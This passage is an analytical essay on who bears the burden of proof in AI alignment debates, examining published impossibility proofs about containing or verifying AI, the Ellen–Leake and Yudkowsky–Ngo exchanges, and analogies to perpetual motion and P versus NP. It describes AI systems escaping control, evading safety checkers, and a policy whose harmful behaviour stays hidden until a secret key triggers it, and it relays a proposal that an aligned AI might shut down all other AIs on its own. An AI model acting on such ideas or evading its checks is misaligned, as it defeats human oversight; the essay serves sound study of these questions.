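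Ellen compares people who keep trying to design safe AGI with those who kept trying to design perpetual motion machines. The comparison works only if the impossibility is already established, as it is for perpetual motion, where the laws of thermodynamics rule out every design. He acknowledges that aeroplanes and Moon rockets also once seemed impossible, so there are precedents for both outcomes. One item on his list of unsolvable problems suggests a third outcome, in which engineers give up part of the goal and build something useful anyway. No distributed database can guarantee consistent answers, constant availability and tolerance of broken connections all at once, so engineers choose which guarantee to relax.

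The most direct challenge to the argument came from Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher who agreed that trying to contain an increasingly capable AI was risky. Leake defended another approach, in which researchers write down a fully formal goal and build a system to pursue it. Leake argued that a system that was aligned and intelligent enough would detect that the spread of machinery was going to kill people and would do something else, shutting down itself and every other AI if there was no other way. If it was also powerful enough to control what happened on Earth, its decisions would determine the outcome, rather than the selection of self-maintaining parts. Leake thought that people could build such a system before any AI did irreversible damage.

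Leake also argued that the first AI, at least, would need no feedback loop. In "one-shot alignment" the first AI takes a single action, probably designing a second AI, so it never has to act, observe the effects and correct itself. It can take its time designing a successor robust enough to keep its goals and repair its own errors more or less forever.

Ellen, a coordinator of the research programme AI Safety Camp, replied that he could also insist on dividing by zero. He said nobody should rely on someone's insistence when the machinery might kill every living species, and added, "The burden of proof is on you." He also argued that the second AI still has to act in a world too complicated for it to model completely. Error-correcting codes can repair a flipped bit, but they can't recognise a harmful plan, and the higher the level of an error, the harder it is even to define.

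The thread was about whether Ellen's argument shows that every AGI must end in extinction, so Leake doesn't have to prove that one-shot alignment would work. He only has to show that the argument doesn't exclude it, and then Ellen would have to close the gap. Ellen tries to do that in his answer about the second AI, which is a better reply than his remark about the burden of proof. That remark would be right if they were discussing whether to build Leake's AI. Leake's argument also has a weak point. He claims that the first AI could design a successor that never goes wrong, which is a very large promise, and he gave no design for either AI.

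Ellen's post contains the question they would need to answer. He writes that no method of control is complete, so what matters is whether the amount of control possible is greater than the amount necessary. Neither of them estimated either quantity. Ellen also says in the post that he left out formal reasoning for brevity, so a reader can't check from it whether the conclusion follows "necessarily".

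Another commenter accepted the danger but disputed calling the problem unsolvable. The commenter asked why people couldn't persuade a machine civilisation to leave the Earth alone, given that parents can toilet-train a child. Ellen replied that evolution had shaped children to listen to the adults they depend on, and that no such pressure would act on the machines. The commenter answered that giving AI such traits by design is the whole point of alignment research, and that Ellen's points were at best arguments that the problem was unsolvable in practice, not that it was logically unsolvable. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also justify restricting AI development. That may well be true, but then he doesn't need to claim logical unsolvability, and his case would be easier to make without it. The commenter later offered India's sacred cows as an example of a more intelligent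 species restraining itself. Ellen answered that restraint would have to hold across virtually the entire population of machines, and that he found quick counterexamples unhelpful.

Two years later, Remmelt Ellen was still pressing the other side to define its terms. In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* (2025), he asks which principles, or which model of the world, people have in mind when they say this. He sets the minimum for alignment at controlling an AGI's components so that, with some guaranteed high probability, they don't cause human extinction. That minimum is much easier to argue about than "100% safe", and his question is a fair one for anyone who says that alignment is possible in principle without explaining further.

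Some researchers would be glad to see Ellen and Landry succeed. In another discussion of their work, a commenter said that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano often talked about how useful it would be to have hard evidence that a current approach is doomed, because the field could then change course. The commenter thought a correct proof that alignment is impossible would probably make Christiano ecstatic, even though it would leave everyone in a frightening position. This account of Christiano's view is second-hand, but the reasoning is sensible. Ellen said that he respected the view. A grant investigator had also warned him that safety researchers would be too attached to their work to read such a proof, and both accounts could be true of different researchers.

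People were still invoking the burden of proof after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In one forum argument, an essayist had argued that AI is dangerous because very different systems could all pass the same test in training. A critic who was also worried about extinction objected that training favours simple systems, so it isn't enough to point out how many could pass. The essayist accepted that this bias exists but thought it too weak to remove the problem, and said that the burden of proof should be on "we know how to do this safely". That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to build something, but it doesn't answer the critic's objection, which was about whether the essayist's explanation was right.

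### Five grounds for assigning the burden

People in these exchanges, and in the debates about burdens generally, give five main reasons for putting the burden on someone else.

One reason to place the burden of proof on someone is that they spoke first. This can settle who must give an argument before the discussion can start, but it has no bearing on what is true or what anyone should do. Ellen claimed impossibility first, so by this rule he owed Leake an argument. Leake then owed him one for the claim about robust successors.

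Another reason to put the burden of proof on someone is that they disagree with the experts. This can bear on whether they are right, because broad agreement among knowledgeable people who have studied a question carefully is evidence. Karnofsky counted it against SI that so few impressive people had endorsed its arguments. Ellen points instead to the mathematician David Hilbert, who spent thirty years on a programme to secure the foundations of mathematics and declared "We will know!" after Kurt Gödel had already found the theorem that defeated it. Gödel's example may encourage outsiders, but he won because he had a proof that other people could check. Experts on AI also disagree about whether alignment is feasible, so there is little consensus to depart from.

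The third ground, that the burden falls on whoever wants to act, is why B has to show that the inspector is safe to rely on. It is less clear who is proposing to act when companies are already building the systems and critics want governments to stop them. Each side can then describe the other as the one who wants a change.

The fourth ground, which Ellen used against Leake, is that one mistake would be worse than the other. It is also about action. If there is a 5% chance that a system will escape control, the chance is still 5% however many people would die as a result. The number of deaths affects whether 5% is acceptable and how much work people should do to check the figure, but it doesn't make an argument for impossibility any stronger.

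The last reason is that one side can get the evidence more easily. This mainly bears on who should do the work. In another thread, a sceptic who thought it impossible to align a superintelligence refused to explain why and told the person asking to read what others had written. A short summary would have taken the sceptic very little effort. He did name a standard, a plan in which a capable alignment researcher can't find obvious ways to fail, and said that no plan had come close.

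The ease of producing evidence can also bear on whether a claim is true, because when someone could easily produce evidence and doesn't, the most likely explanation may be that they don't have it. Landry had a $170,000 grant for his formal work, and Ellen said that most of the argument already existed in formal terms. When readers asked for it, he explained that the main obstacle was rewriting it in language that AI safety researchers would follow, and that they would have to work about as hard to understand it. If the rewriting is that much work, the lack of a published proof is only weak evidence that there isn't one, but that evidence gets stronger the longer no proof appears.

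## What do the published impossibility proofs establish?

Nobody can check Landry's proof until it is published, but several other impossibility results about AI safety are in print. An impossibility result is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, no method can meet a stated set of requirements. If one of these results covered every possible design and its assumptions held for real systems, A would have met the burden of persuasion.

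The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed journal article. It builds on the halting problem, the task of determining from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write another program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H would be wrong about this program either way.

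### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that anyone with a perfect harm checker could use it to solve the halting problem. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone.
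3. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, when T finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
4. If T halts, HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there.
5. The checker therefore answers "harmful" about HaltHarm exactly when T halts on I, and nobody has to run HaltHarm to find out.
6. This works for every T and I, so the checker solves the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so there is no such checker.

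The proof is correct. It is also a little stronger than it looks, because HaltHarm is a single program that takes T and I as its input, and no checker can be right about even that one program on every input. If B had claimed that the inspector could tell harmful from harmless for every program the system might write, B would have to withdraw the claim.

The theorem doesn't rule out safe programs, or proofs that a particular program is safe. A program that prints "hello" and stops is safe, and anyone who reads it can see why. For any finite list of programs, a table with the correct answer next to each one is a checker that is right about all of them, though the theorem doesn't help anyone fill in the table.

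A could draw the weaker conclusion that B might build something safe and be unable to prove it. In any fixed system of axioms and rules that proves only true statements, some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless. If they all could, a checker could settle every case by searching through all possible proofs while simulating the program, until it either found a proof or the simulation reached the harmful routine. No checker can settle every case. But B chooses what to build, and can choose something that can be proved safe.

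A commenter made much the same point in *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a forum thread proposing a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. They said that people need just one aligned AI, not a tester that works on every AI. To rule that out, a theorem would have to show that nobody can prove *any* AI aligned, and the commenter knew of no problem for which anyone had proved a result like that. Another participant suggested that an aligned AI might have to solve something like the halting problem to predict its own effects on the world. That was a guess about where to look for a proof, and nobody in the thread produced one.

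Alfonseca and colleagues try to connect the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that its programming language includes an instruction to harm people. But a machine that is able to run HaltHarm isn't necessarily disposed to run it. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could work through any program by hand without hurting anyone.

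They also illustrate how hard these questions can be with "busy beavers", tiny idealised computers that do as much as possible before they halt. In 2021, researchers believed that about 40 machines with five internal states would never halt, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since resolved these cases. It enumerates 181,385,789 five-state machines and decides whether each one halts, using software that checks every step of the proof. The halting problem is still undecidable in general, but people can now answer it for every five-state machine. A could fairly reply that this was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, and that the record six-state machine in 2021 ran for more than 10^36,534 steps.

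### Ways round the theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Without that last clause, a checker that blocked every program would meet the requirement. A useful checker could fall somewhere between one that blocks everything and one that is always right.

A checker can get around the theorem by rejecting some safe programs. In the proof, all harm comes from one routine, so a checker could reject any program whose text mentions that routine. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would also reject some safe programs that mention the routine and never run it. It wouldn't have to simulate anything, although Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a solution must. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into something a computer can run, already work like this. Many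 reject a program that tries to multiply a number by a word, even if the computer would never reach that line.

Real harm can't be reduced to a single routine, because the same action, such as sending an email, is usually fine and occasionally terrible. B could fall back on allowing the system only a short list of fixed actions, but the theorem doesn't establish how much useful work the system could still do.

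Programmers can also use a restricted language, for example one in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions. Every program in such a language stops, so nobody can use it to write HaltHarm for a T that might run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can prove useful things about restricted programs with restricted inputs, and have done so for train scheduling. They think this can't help with superintelligence, because its makers would need an unrestricted language and would give it the state of the world as input. That may be a good forecast, but it isn't part of the theorem. Some programs in an unrestricted language are also easy to check, such as the "hello" program.

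Another option is to limit how long the program runs. Simulating a program's first million steps shows whether it reaches the harmful routine in that time, even though no method can always tell whether a program will *ever* reach it. The operator then has to stop the real program after a million steps. This gives less assurance in practice, because a program can do something in its first million steps that causes harm later, such as starting another program on someone else's computer.

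Alfonseca and colleagues say that, at best, the error rate can be made arbitrarily small but never zero. They point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and admit that computability theory can't settle the question.

### Do machines that halt solve the problem?

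Melo, Máximo and colleagues gave the most direct reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They accept that no checker can judge an arbitrary AI, and conclude that developers shouldn't build arbitrary AIs. They argue that developers should instead start with components proved to have the right property, combine them only in ways that preserve it, and make sure the system always reaches a final state after a limited number of steps.

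Melo and colleagues give the example of a neural network that always finishes its calculation and takes inputs of L bits, so there are 2^L possible inputs. A "judge" function takes an input and the network's output and returns true or false. Running it on every input decides whether the network is aligned by the judge's standard. They call this decidable but intractable, meaning that it would take far too long, and suggest roughly 2^80 cases as a practical limit. At a billion billion cases a second, 2^80 cases would take two weeks. Ten characters of ordinary text take up 80 bits, and an eleventh would raise the time to nearly ten years.

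Despite the paper's title, guaranteeing that a program halts isn't enough to make its safety decidable. For example, a program could read a whole number n, run T for n steps, and do harm if T has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but it does harm on some input if and only if T halts, so no checker can decide for every program of this kind whether it is safe. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem only because they also limit the length of the input. If the machine's memory is limited as well, safety is decidable even for a program that loops forever, because a computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states and a checker with enough time could explore them all. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that real computers are finite in this way, but answer that a single megabit already gives 2^1,000,000 states. So a developer needs a system small or simple enough to check, and limiting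 its running time is one way to get one.

Melo and colleagues also propose an easier approach, which resembles B's inspector. The judge checks each output before the system releases it and replaces any it rejects with a stock answer it accepts. Every output the system releases is then certain to pass the judge. This is sound, but somebody still has to write the judge, which they call the main difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time could also approve a dozen individually harmless steps that are harmful together.

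The paper also discusses a related problem with agents, in which a language model that always finishes its answer may run inside a loop that never ends. A counter that shuts down the whole loop would fix that. The paper also suggests subtracting from the system's reward a penalty that grows with time, and says this guarantees eventual halting. That is true only if the system pursues that reward. The paper can't assume it does, because whether a system pursues the objective its designers gave it is the question the paper sets out to answer. The paper claims only to have made alignment decidable, not to have solved it.

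In a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) disputes even that. He grants that people can check one fixed, finite system, but argues that a general AI will modify itself and become a different one. He uses a 1950 theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. The theorem's proof also uses the halting problem, by constructing, for any given program, a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. He concludes that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe unless its behaviour has stopped changing.

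That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a program adds an entry to its own phone directory every day and can do nothing except print entries. Its behaviour keeps changing, but one short proof covers all its future versions. He would presumably call this program narrow rather than general, but even for general systems, his theorem again shows only that no single procedure can judge them all, not that every one of them is beyond proof. A system that rewrites itself within a fixed memory is still one finite machine, so his objection to Melo and colleagues applies only to systems that can get more hardware. He is right that checking today's version of a system doesn't automatically cover later versions.

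### The wider family

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey more than forty results from mathematics, physics, economics and AI. They sort the results into five categories and trace most of them to a mismatch in size, such as that between a limited number of observations and the unlimited number of theories that fit them. The last column of the table gives a common way to cope with each kind of limit.

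| Category | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction: limits on what anyone can prove or compute | Rice's theorem: if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can sort all programs correctly | Prove how a chosen program behaves |
| Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data | Behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences; a chess player who loses may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well | Add assumptions or another kind of evidence |
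| Induction: limited experience fits many theories | "No free lunch" theorems: averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well | Use knowledge of which problems actually come up |
| Tradeoffs: nobody can have every good thing at once | Arrow's theorem: no way of combining ranked votes satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions | Give up one of the conditions |
| Intractability: the answer exists but takes too much time or memory | A shallow neural network may need exponentially more parts to do what a deep one does | Use the deep one |

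The survey also records which claims have proofs, and some well-known ones don't. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, is an observation, not a theorem. Whether anyone could always switch off an intelligent agent is an open question, and the existing results hold only under limited assumptions.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey qualifies Yampolskiy's own claim that people can't control a superior intelligence. It describes the proof as less than fully rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions", meaning conditions that create paradoxes, such as an order to disobey that same order. The proof covers only explicit control, where the system takes its instructions literally. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves, which suggests that the theorem is about a kind of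 control that people already do without. They conclude that the deductive results overall rule out 100% guarantees, the standard that Yampolskiy sets and his critics call unnecessary.

### Two preprints that claim much more

In 2025 Jasper Yao claimed to prove far more than this in two preprints. *The Alignment Trap* argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, and offers five separate lines of proof. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* argues that any neural network capable enough to be useful must be full of catastrophic failures. Researchers can post preprints without peer review. *The Alignment Trap* names no journal or conference, and Yao says that language models helped develop its proofs and that a formal computer check of the main theorems is still in progress. The proofs may still be correct, but readers can't assume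 that a referee has checked them for mistakes.

One of the main theorems in *The Alignment Trap* is that safe networks have "measure zero". A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each possible setting of these parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Measure generalises volume. A line on a sheet of paper has no area, so its measure on the sheet is zero, and a dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting it exactly.

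Yao's proof starts by supposing that the safe settings have nonzero volume. There must then be a safe setting w where safe settings fill almost all of any small enough ball around it. A setting counts as safe if its safety margin, which changes continuously with the parameters, is at least ε. Yao says that a slight move from w in the direction that shrinks the margin can always bring it below ε. There would then be unsafe settings arbitrarily close to w, which Yao takes to be a contradiction.

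This doesn't work. The margin changes continuously, so if it is 0.5 at w and ε is 0.1, it stays near 0.5 throughout a small enough ball around w, and that ball contains only safe settings. Even if every ball did contain some unsafe settings, their total volume might be zero, just as the fractions have a total length of zero even though every stretch of the number line contains some.

A network with a single unit refutes the theorem as stated. The unit takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs max(0, wx + b), where w and b are its parameters, and any output above zero counts as harmful. It is safe on every input if b ≤ −|w|. If w and b can each be anything from −1 to 1, a quarter of all settings are safe, and about 23% are still safe if the input can range from −1.1 to 1.1. The safe settings always output zero, but the theorem doesn't require the network to be useful.

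Yao also tested 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (rules that give an output for each input) and found that 0.372% of them, about 186, met a safety threshold. Yao presents the experiment as support for the theorem, though it used a different kind of system. The result supports the claim that safe policies are rare, but not that they have measure zero, because then he would have expected to find none.

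Even if the theorem were true, it would be about picking networks at random. Yao calculates that finding a safe setting by random picking would take around 2^1,000,000 attempts for a network with a million parameters. Random settings almost never produce a grammatical sentence either, yet training finds settings that do, because it repeatedly adjusts the parameters in a direction that reduces the error. Training can even reach a target of measure zero. For example, if training penalises the squared difference between two parameters that start at 5 and 1, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1/4 moves both to 3. The settings where the two parameters are equal form a line, which has no area. Yao argues that a typical path would miss a sufficiently thin target, but a training path isn't typical if the training is designed to reach that target.

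However, developers can only train for what they can measure. They can easily measure whether a model predicted the next word, but not whether it would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of. This is a serious worry about any inspector that B trains, and it doesn't depend on the measure-zero argument.

### Is safety too hard to check?

Yao also proves that checking a policy for perfect safety is "coNP-complete". A yes-or-no question belongs to the class coNP if every "no" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Checking safety is in coNP because a single harmful input shows that a policy is unsafe. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all cases of such a problem quickly.

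One such problem is deciding whether a logical formula with m variables is true for all 2^m ways of setting them true or false. Yao turns any formula into a policy that acts safely when the formula comes out true and unsafely when it comes out false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, so Yao correctly concludes that a fast way to check every policy would also be a fast way to check every formula.

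Yao then tries to extend the proof to systems that only have to be nearly safe. If the formula is ever false, it is false for at least one of the 2^m inputs, so the proof also covers any permitted failure rate below 1 in 2^m. This limit falls as m grows, so Yao is wrong that the proof covers a rate of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. Yao says society would demand that rate of high-stakes systems. One in a billion is below the limit only if m is 29 or less, when there are at most 537 million inputs and a computer could try them all. When m is 100, the proof covers only failure rates below about one in 10^30. A tester would need about three billion random trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, provided that the trials resemble real use.

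The hardness theorem is also a worst-case result. There is probably no fast way to check *every* policy, including deliberately obscure ones, but some policies are easy to check. One built from the formula "it is raining or it isn't", for example, is obviously safe. Yao expects this objection and replies that a capable AI will search for the rare cases where its constraints fail, which turns every deployment into a worst case. This reply confuses the choice of input with the choice of policy. A hostile system might well look for the worst input, so B's safety claim has to cover every input. But the theorem is about the worst policy, and B can write an inspector that is easy to check.

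If training produces the inspector, nobody has chosen it for being easy to check. Yao describes a policy whose harmful behaviour stays hidden until the policy receives a secret key, so finding the behaviour is as hard as breaking a cipher. The theorem is therefore a reasonable warning against training a large model first and hoping to verify it afterwards, and Melo and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Yao also lists systems that are safe by construction among the possible ways forward and writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the preprint.

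### Universal approximators

The other preprint is about universal approximators, families of networks that can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. Yao says a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney shows that almost every smooth function is dense with "catastrophes", places where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. If so, a large network chosen at random would almost certainly be full of them. But Whitney proved in 1955 that the singular points of a typical smooth map from one plane to another lie along curves, which take up no area. Developers also don't choose networks at random, so Yao's argument has the same weakness as the argument from measure zero.

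Yao also argues that a family of networks that can approximate every function can approximate the catastrophic ones, and concludes that any useful member of the family "must exhibit dense catastrophic failures". But the family can include networks that fail this way without every useful member doing so. B could reply that, by the same property, if there is a continuous function that gives safe and useful answers, some network in the family approximates it as closely as anyone likes.

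Yao's remaining evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a different answer. Yao infers that the tasks themselves are unstable, so any network that does them well must be unstable too. But a picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda after someone alters a few pixels. The network's new answer counts as a mistake only because the right answer hasn't changed. Adversarial examples are good evidence that existing networks are fragile, and A could cite them for that without any theorem about approximation.

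### A parallel case: hallucination

Researchers have had a similar argument about hallucination, which is when a language model states falsehoods as facts. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli count a model as hallucinating whenever its output differs from the correct one. They list the possible models and, separately, the possible questions. They then define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models up to the same place in the model list. The tenth model, for example, is wrong about the tenth question and every later one. The proof shows that no model can answer correctly in every world that a computer could describe.

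Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang replied in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model can decline to answer. They describe a system that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never states a falsehood. Xu and colleagues' definition would still count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. So although no model can answer everything correctly, a model can avoid making things up, which is what most people who complain about hallucination want.

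Declining to answer has a drawback, as rejecting some safe programs does, because a model that says "I don't know" too often is useless. The database example doesn't show that a general-purpose model could be both useful and free of invented facts. Kalai and colleagues think models guess partly because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, and developers could change that scoring.

### Questions to ask about an impossibility proof

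- Does it show that every case fails, or only that no single method handles every case? A needs the stronger version to reject B's inspector without examining it.
- Who chooses the case? A developer can choose a design that is easy to check. Someone handed a finished model can't.
- What does it assume? In the thread about the prize, a commenter imagined a company's chief executive telling a senator that the proof's assumptions didn't apply to his product. That would be a proper answer if he said which assumption failed and showed that it did.
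- Is the requirement stricter than anyone needs? Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a more intelligent system will do. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability would be enough, and the proof doesn't answer that.
- Do its terms have their ordinary meanings? A "catastrophe" may be only a sharp change in a network's output, which is what a spam filter needs in order to separate two similar emails.
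- Would the same reasoning rule out something that already exists? If so, either an assumption is false or the theorem is about something else.
- Has anyone independent checked it, and did they check the title too? *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* passed peer review and its proof is sound, but the theorem is only that no checker is right about every program.

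## When can a design be rejected before it is built?

None of those theorems lets A reject B's inspector without looking at it. Physicists and patent examiners do reject some machines that way. The usual example is the perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever with no supply of energy. Nothing creates or destroys energy, so no machine can keep giving out more than it takes in. An examiner can therefore reject a design for one without finding the faulty part, however complicated the design is.

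### Perpetual motion

An American patent examiner normally accepts an applicant's word that an invention works. If a skilled person would have reason to doubt it, the applicant has to produce evidence. Conservation of energy is reason enough to doubt a perpetual motion machine. Under the Patent Office's manual, examiners don't ordinarily require a working model, except for perpetual motion.

In 1979 Joseph Newman applied for a patent on a device he said put out more energy than it took in. The Patent Office refused, and he sued. A former head of the office, reviewing the case for the court, called Newman's evidence overwhelming, but the judge wanted a test. In 1986 the National Bureau of Standards ran the device and measured less energy coming out than going in under every condition it tried. The law had put a burden of production on Newman, which a working machine would have met.

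This is fair to inventors because the evidence for the law comes from a great many experiments that had nothing to do with Newman, and because the law clearly covers his device. Yudkowsky's *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026), mostly drafted in 2021, explains how a law can cover a machine that nobody has examined. In the 1990s a man Yudkowsky calls Mr. L told a mailing list that he had designed an engine that would push a spaceship forward without throwing anything backward. Weights ran round the inside of a drum, faster on one side than the other, and L thought they would press harder on the fast side. Readers pointed out that whatever speeds the weights up and slows them down gets an equal push the other way. L answered that he had added "compensators" and that a spreadsheet showed a net thrust, but he kept both secret.

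The engine could be rejected without seeing the spreadsheet. Whenever two of its parts interact, one gains exactly the momentum that the other loses, so the changes add up to zero: Δp₁ + Δp₂ = 0. If a spreadsheet that models ordinary parts gets a total other than zero, it contains a mistake, no matter how many wheels the engine has. Yudkowsky thinks L should have started with a single step that breaks this rule, since the design needed at least one.

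L could instead have claimed to have found new physics. That claim would be unlikely but not contradictory, and a prototype hovering in mid-air would be good evidence for it. It is therefore sensible to ask for a working model, because a model, unlike a drawing, could show that the law is wrong.

A barrier of this kind also helps people find the flaw in a design. The essay quotes Carl Feynman's childhood memory, which he says he hasn't fact-checked, of going through the plans for a generator with his father, the physicist Richard Feynman. The generator would supposedly run on heat from the air. Its promoters had built half of it, and that half worked as far as they could test it. The Feynmans found the flaw in the other half, a heat exchanger that was supposed to take in warm freon and cool air and give out hot freon and cold air, even though heat doesn't flow from cool air to warm freon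 unless something drives it.

Even conservation of momentum depends on assumptions. In 2003 the physicist Jack Wisdom calculated that a body in curved spacetime could shift its position by repeatedly changing its shape, without pushing anything away. The effect is far too small to be useful to a spaceship. But Wisdom could name the assumption he had dropped, which was that space is flat, and L could not name one.

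### Barriers to proving that P and NP differ

Computer scientists have a more modest kind of barrier. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, filling in a huge sudoku may take a very long time, but a computer can quickly check a finished grid. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

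In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why a family of attempts to settle whether P equals NP must fail. They imagined giving every program an oracle, a device that instantly answers questions of one kind. They described one oracle that would make P and NP the same and another that would make them different. Many proofs, including Turing's proof about halting, work equally well whatever oracle the programs have. A proof like that can't show that P and NP differ, because it would also show that they differ with the first oracle, which is false. It can't show that they are equal either, because the second oracle makes them different. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that another family of proofs must also fail if certain codes are hard to break.

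A referee can therefore ask which step of a new proof would fail if programs had an oracle. If no step would, the proof is wrong, and the referee can stop reading. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved a theorem about how much a weak computer can learn by questioning a powerful expert who may be lying. The theorem is false for some oracles, so any proof of it must have a step that fails with those oracles. In Shamir's proof, that step turns logical formulas into polynomials.

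Unlike conservation of energy, which rules out the machine itself, these barriers rule out only some ways of proving that P and NP differ, so researchers who know about them look for others.

In the comments on *Cat-Belling Problems*, one reader suggested that critics may ask which step breaks the rule only if they can name a rule. If Alice has a fourteen-step proof of a known theorem and Bob asks which step deals with the essential difficulty, she can fairly say that every step is elementary and that together they work. But if she claims to have proved that P and NP differ, Bob can ask which step fails when oracles are added, because a proof that holds for every oracle can't settle the question. Another reader objected that a critic could always turn the problem itself into a rule, such as "nobody has done this yet". The critic therefore needs to support the rule separately.

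### Does alignment have a law like that?

Yudkowsky thinks he knows a principle that rules out some alignment proposals before they are built. In a written debate in late 2021, he told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thought him too confident, "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours." The principle concerns what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, or "navigating a path through time" to a destination. He thinks that a system able to do very hard things must choose its actions by where they lead, and that this pattern is simple enough to carry over into situations the system was never trained for. If he is right, proposals to get the ability without the danger would fail.

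Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three pennies less. Expected utility theory describes mathematically how agents can avoid losses like this, by choosing as if they gave every outcome a value and weighted it by its probability. Yudkowsky said that to understand the idea as he does, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe", perhaps working out a few dozen times how to take money from an agent whose choices don't fit the theory.

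The mathematics correctly shows which patterns of choice lose money, but it doesn't show that a trained AI system will have dangerous goals or that B's inspector would miss them. Those claims need a further argument, and Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had one.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, reviewed years of Yudkowsky's writing to work out what he meant. On Shimi's reading, Yudkowsky has a compressed explanation of why some kinds of idea turn out right, and it is much better for identifying what won't work than for predicting what will happen. Shimi gives the example of a restaurant where the same dish has been excellent twenty times. A customer who doesn't know why can't tell whether it will still be good after the cook leaves. The limit on prediction would explain why Yudkowsky is reluctant to forecast. Thermodynamics similarly rules out some engines but doesn't predict which will sell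 best. Shimi still thought the biggest difficulty was telling good knowledge of this sort from bad.

Ngo wanted a testable version of the principle. He asked how much of its support came from successful predictions, for instance in economics, and Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. In another session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between about 2008 and 2015. Yudkowsky had just counted the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it. So Yudkowsky evidently gave such predictions some weight.

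In later comments Ngo explained that he kept asking because a theory that sweeping can fit almost any outcome. For example, if AI killed everyone, someone with a grand theory connecting AI to capitalism could say that capitalism had always been getting more destructive. Ngo didn't mind Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions, but he was asking what outsiders should believe if they have no time to absorb them.

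John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used utility theory to predict that a bacterium wouldn't waste energy turning one chemical into another and back again. More generally, it should be possible to give each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses reactions that lower the total value. If biologists found an exception and could find no hidden purpose for it, Wentworth would count that heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed the example and wanted more. The prediction properly tests whether the theory describes bacteria, but its success would provide little evidence about whether developers can train a powerful AI to stay within limits.

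In 2008, Yudkowsky argued at length about AI systems that improve themselves. He didn't foresee the large gains that then came from training neural networks on far more hardware. He later told Ngo that his arguments about self-improvement weren't false, but that other things had happened first. Ngo replied that anyone using such an argument to predict the future needs an extra premise, that nothing else will make the principle much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state that premise out loud. A patent examiner doesn't need it to reject a motor design, because every motor uses energy.

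One reader complained that Yudkowsky's side of the debates amounted to "Trust me". The reader thought that if Einstein had announced a result of special relativity in 1906 and said that nobody could understand it without homework he couldn't describe, people should have shifted their views only a little. Shimi replied that Yudkowsky's older essays contain the explanations, but that finding them takes a lot of work. Yudkowsky may well be right but unable to explain why, so his judgement is some evidence against B's inspector, about as much as any other experienced critic's opinion.

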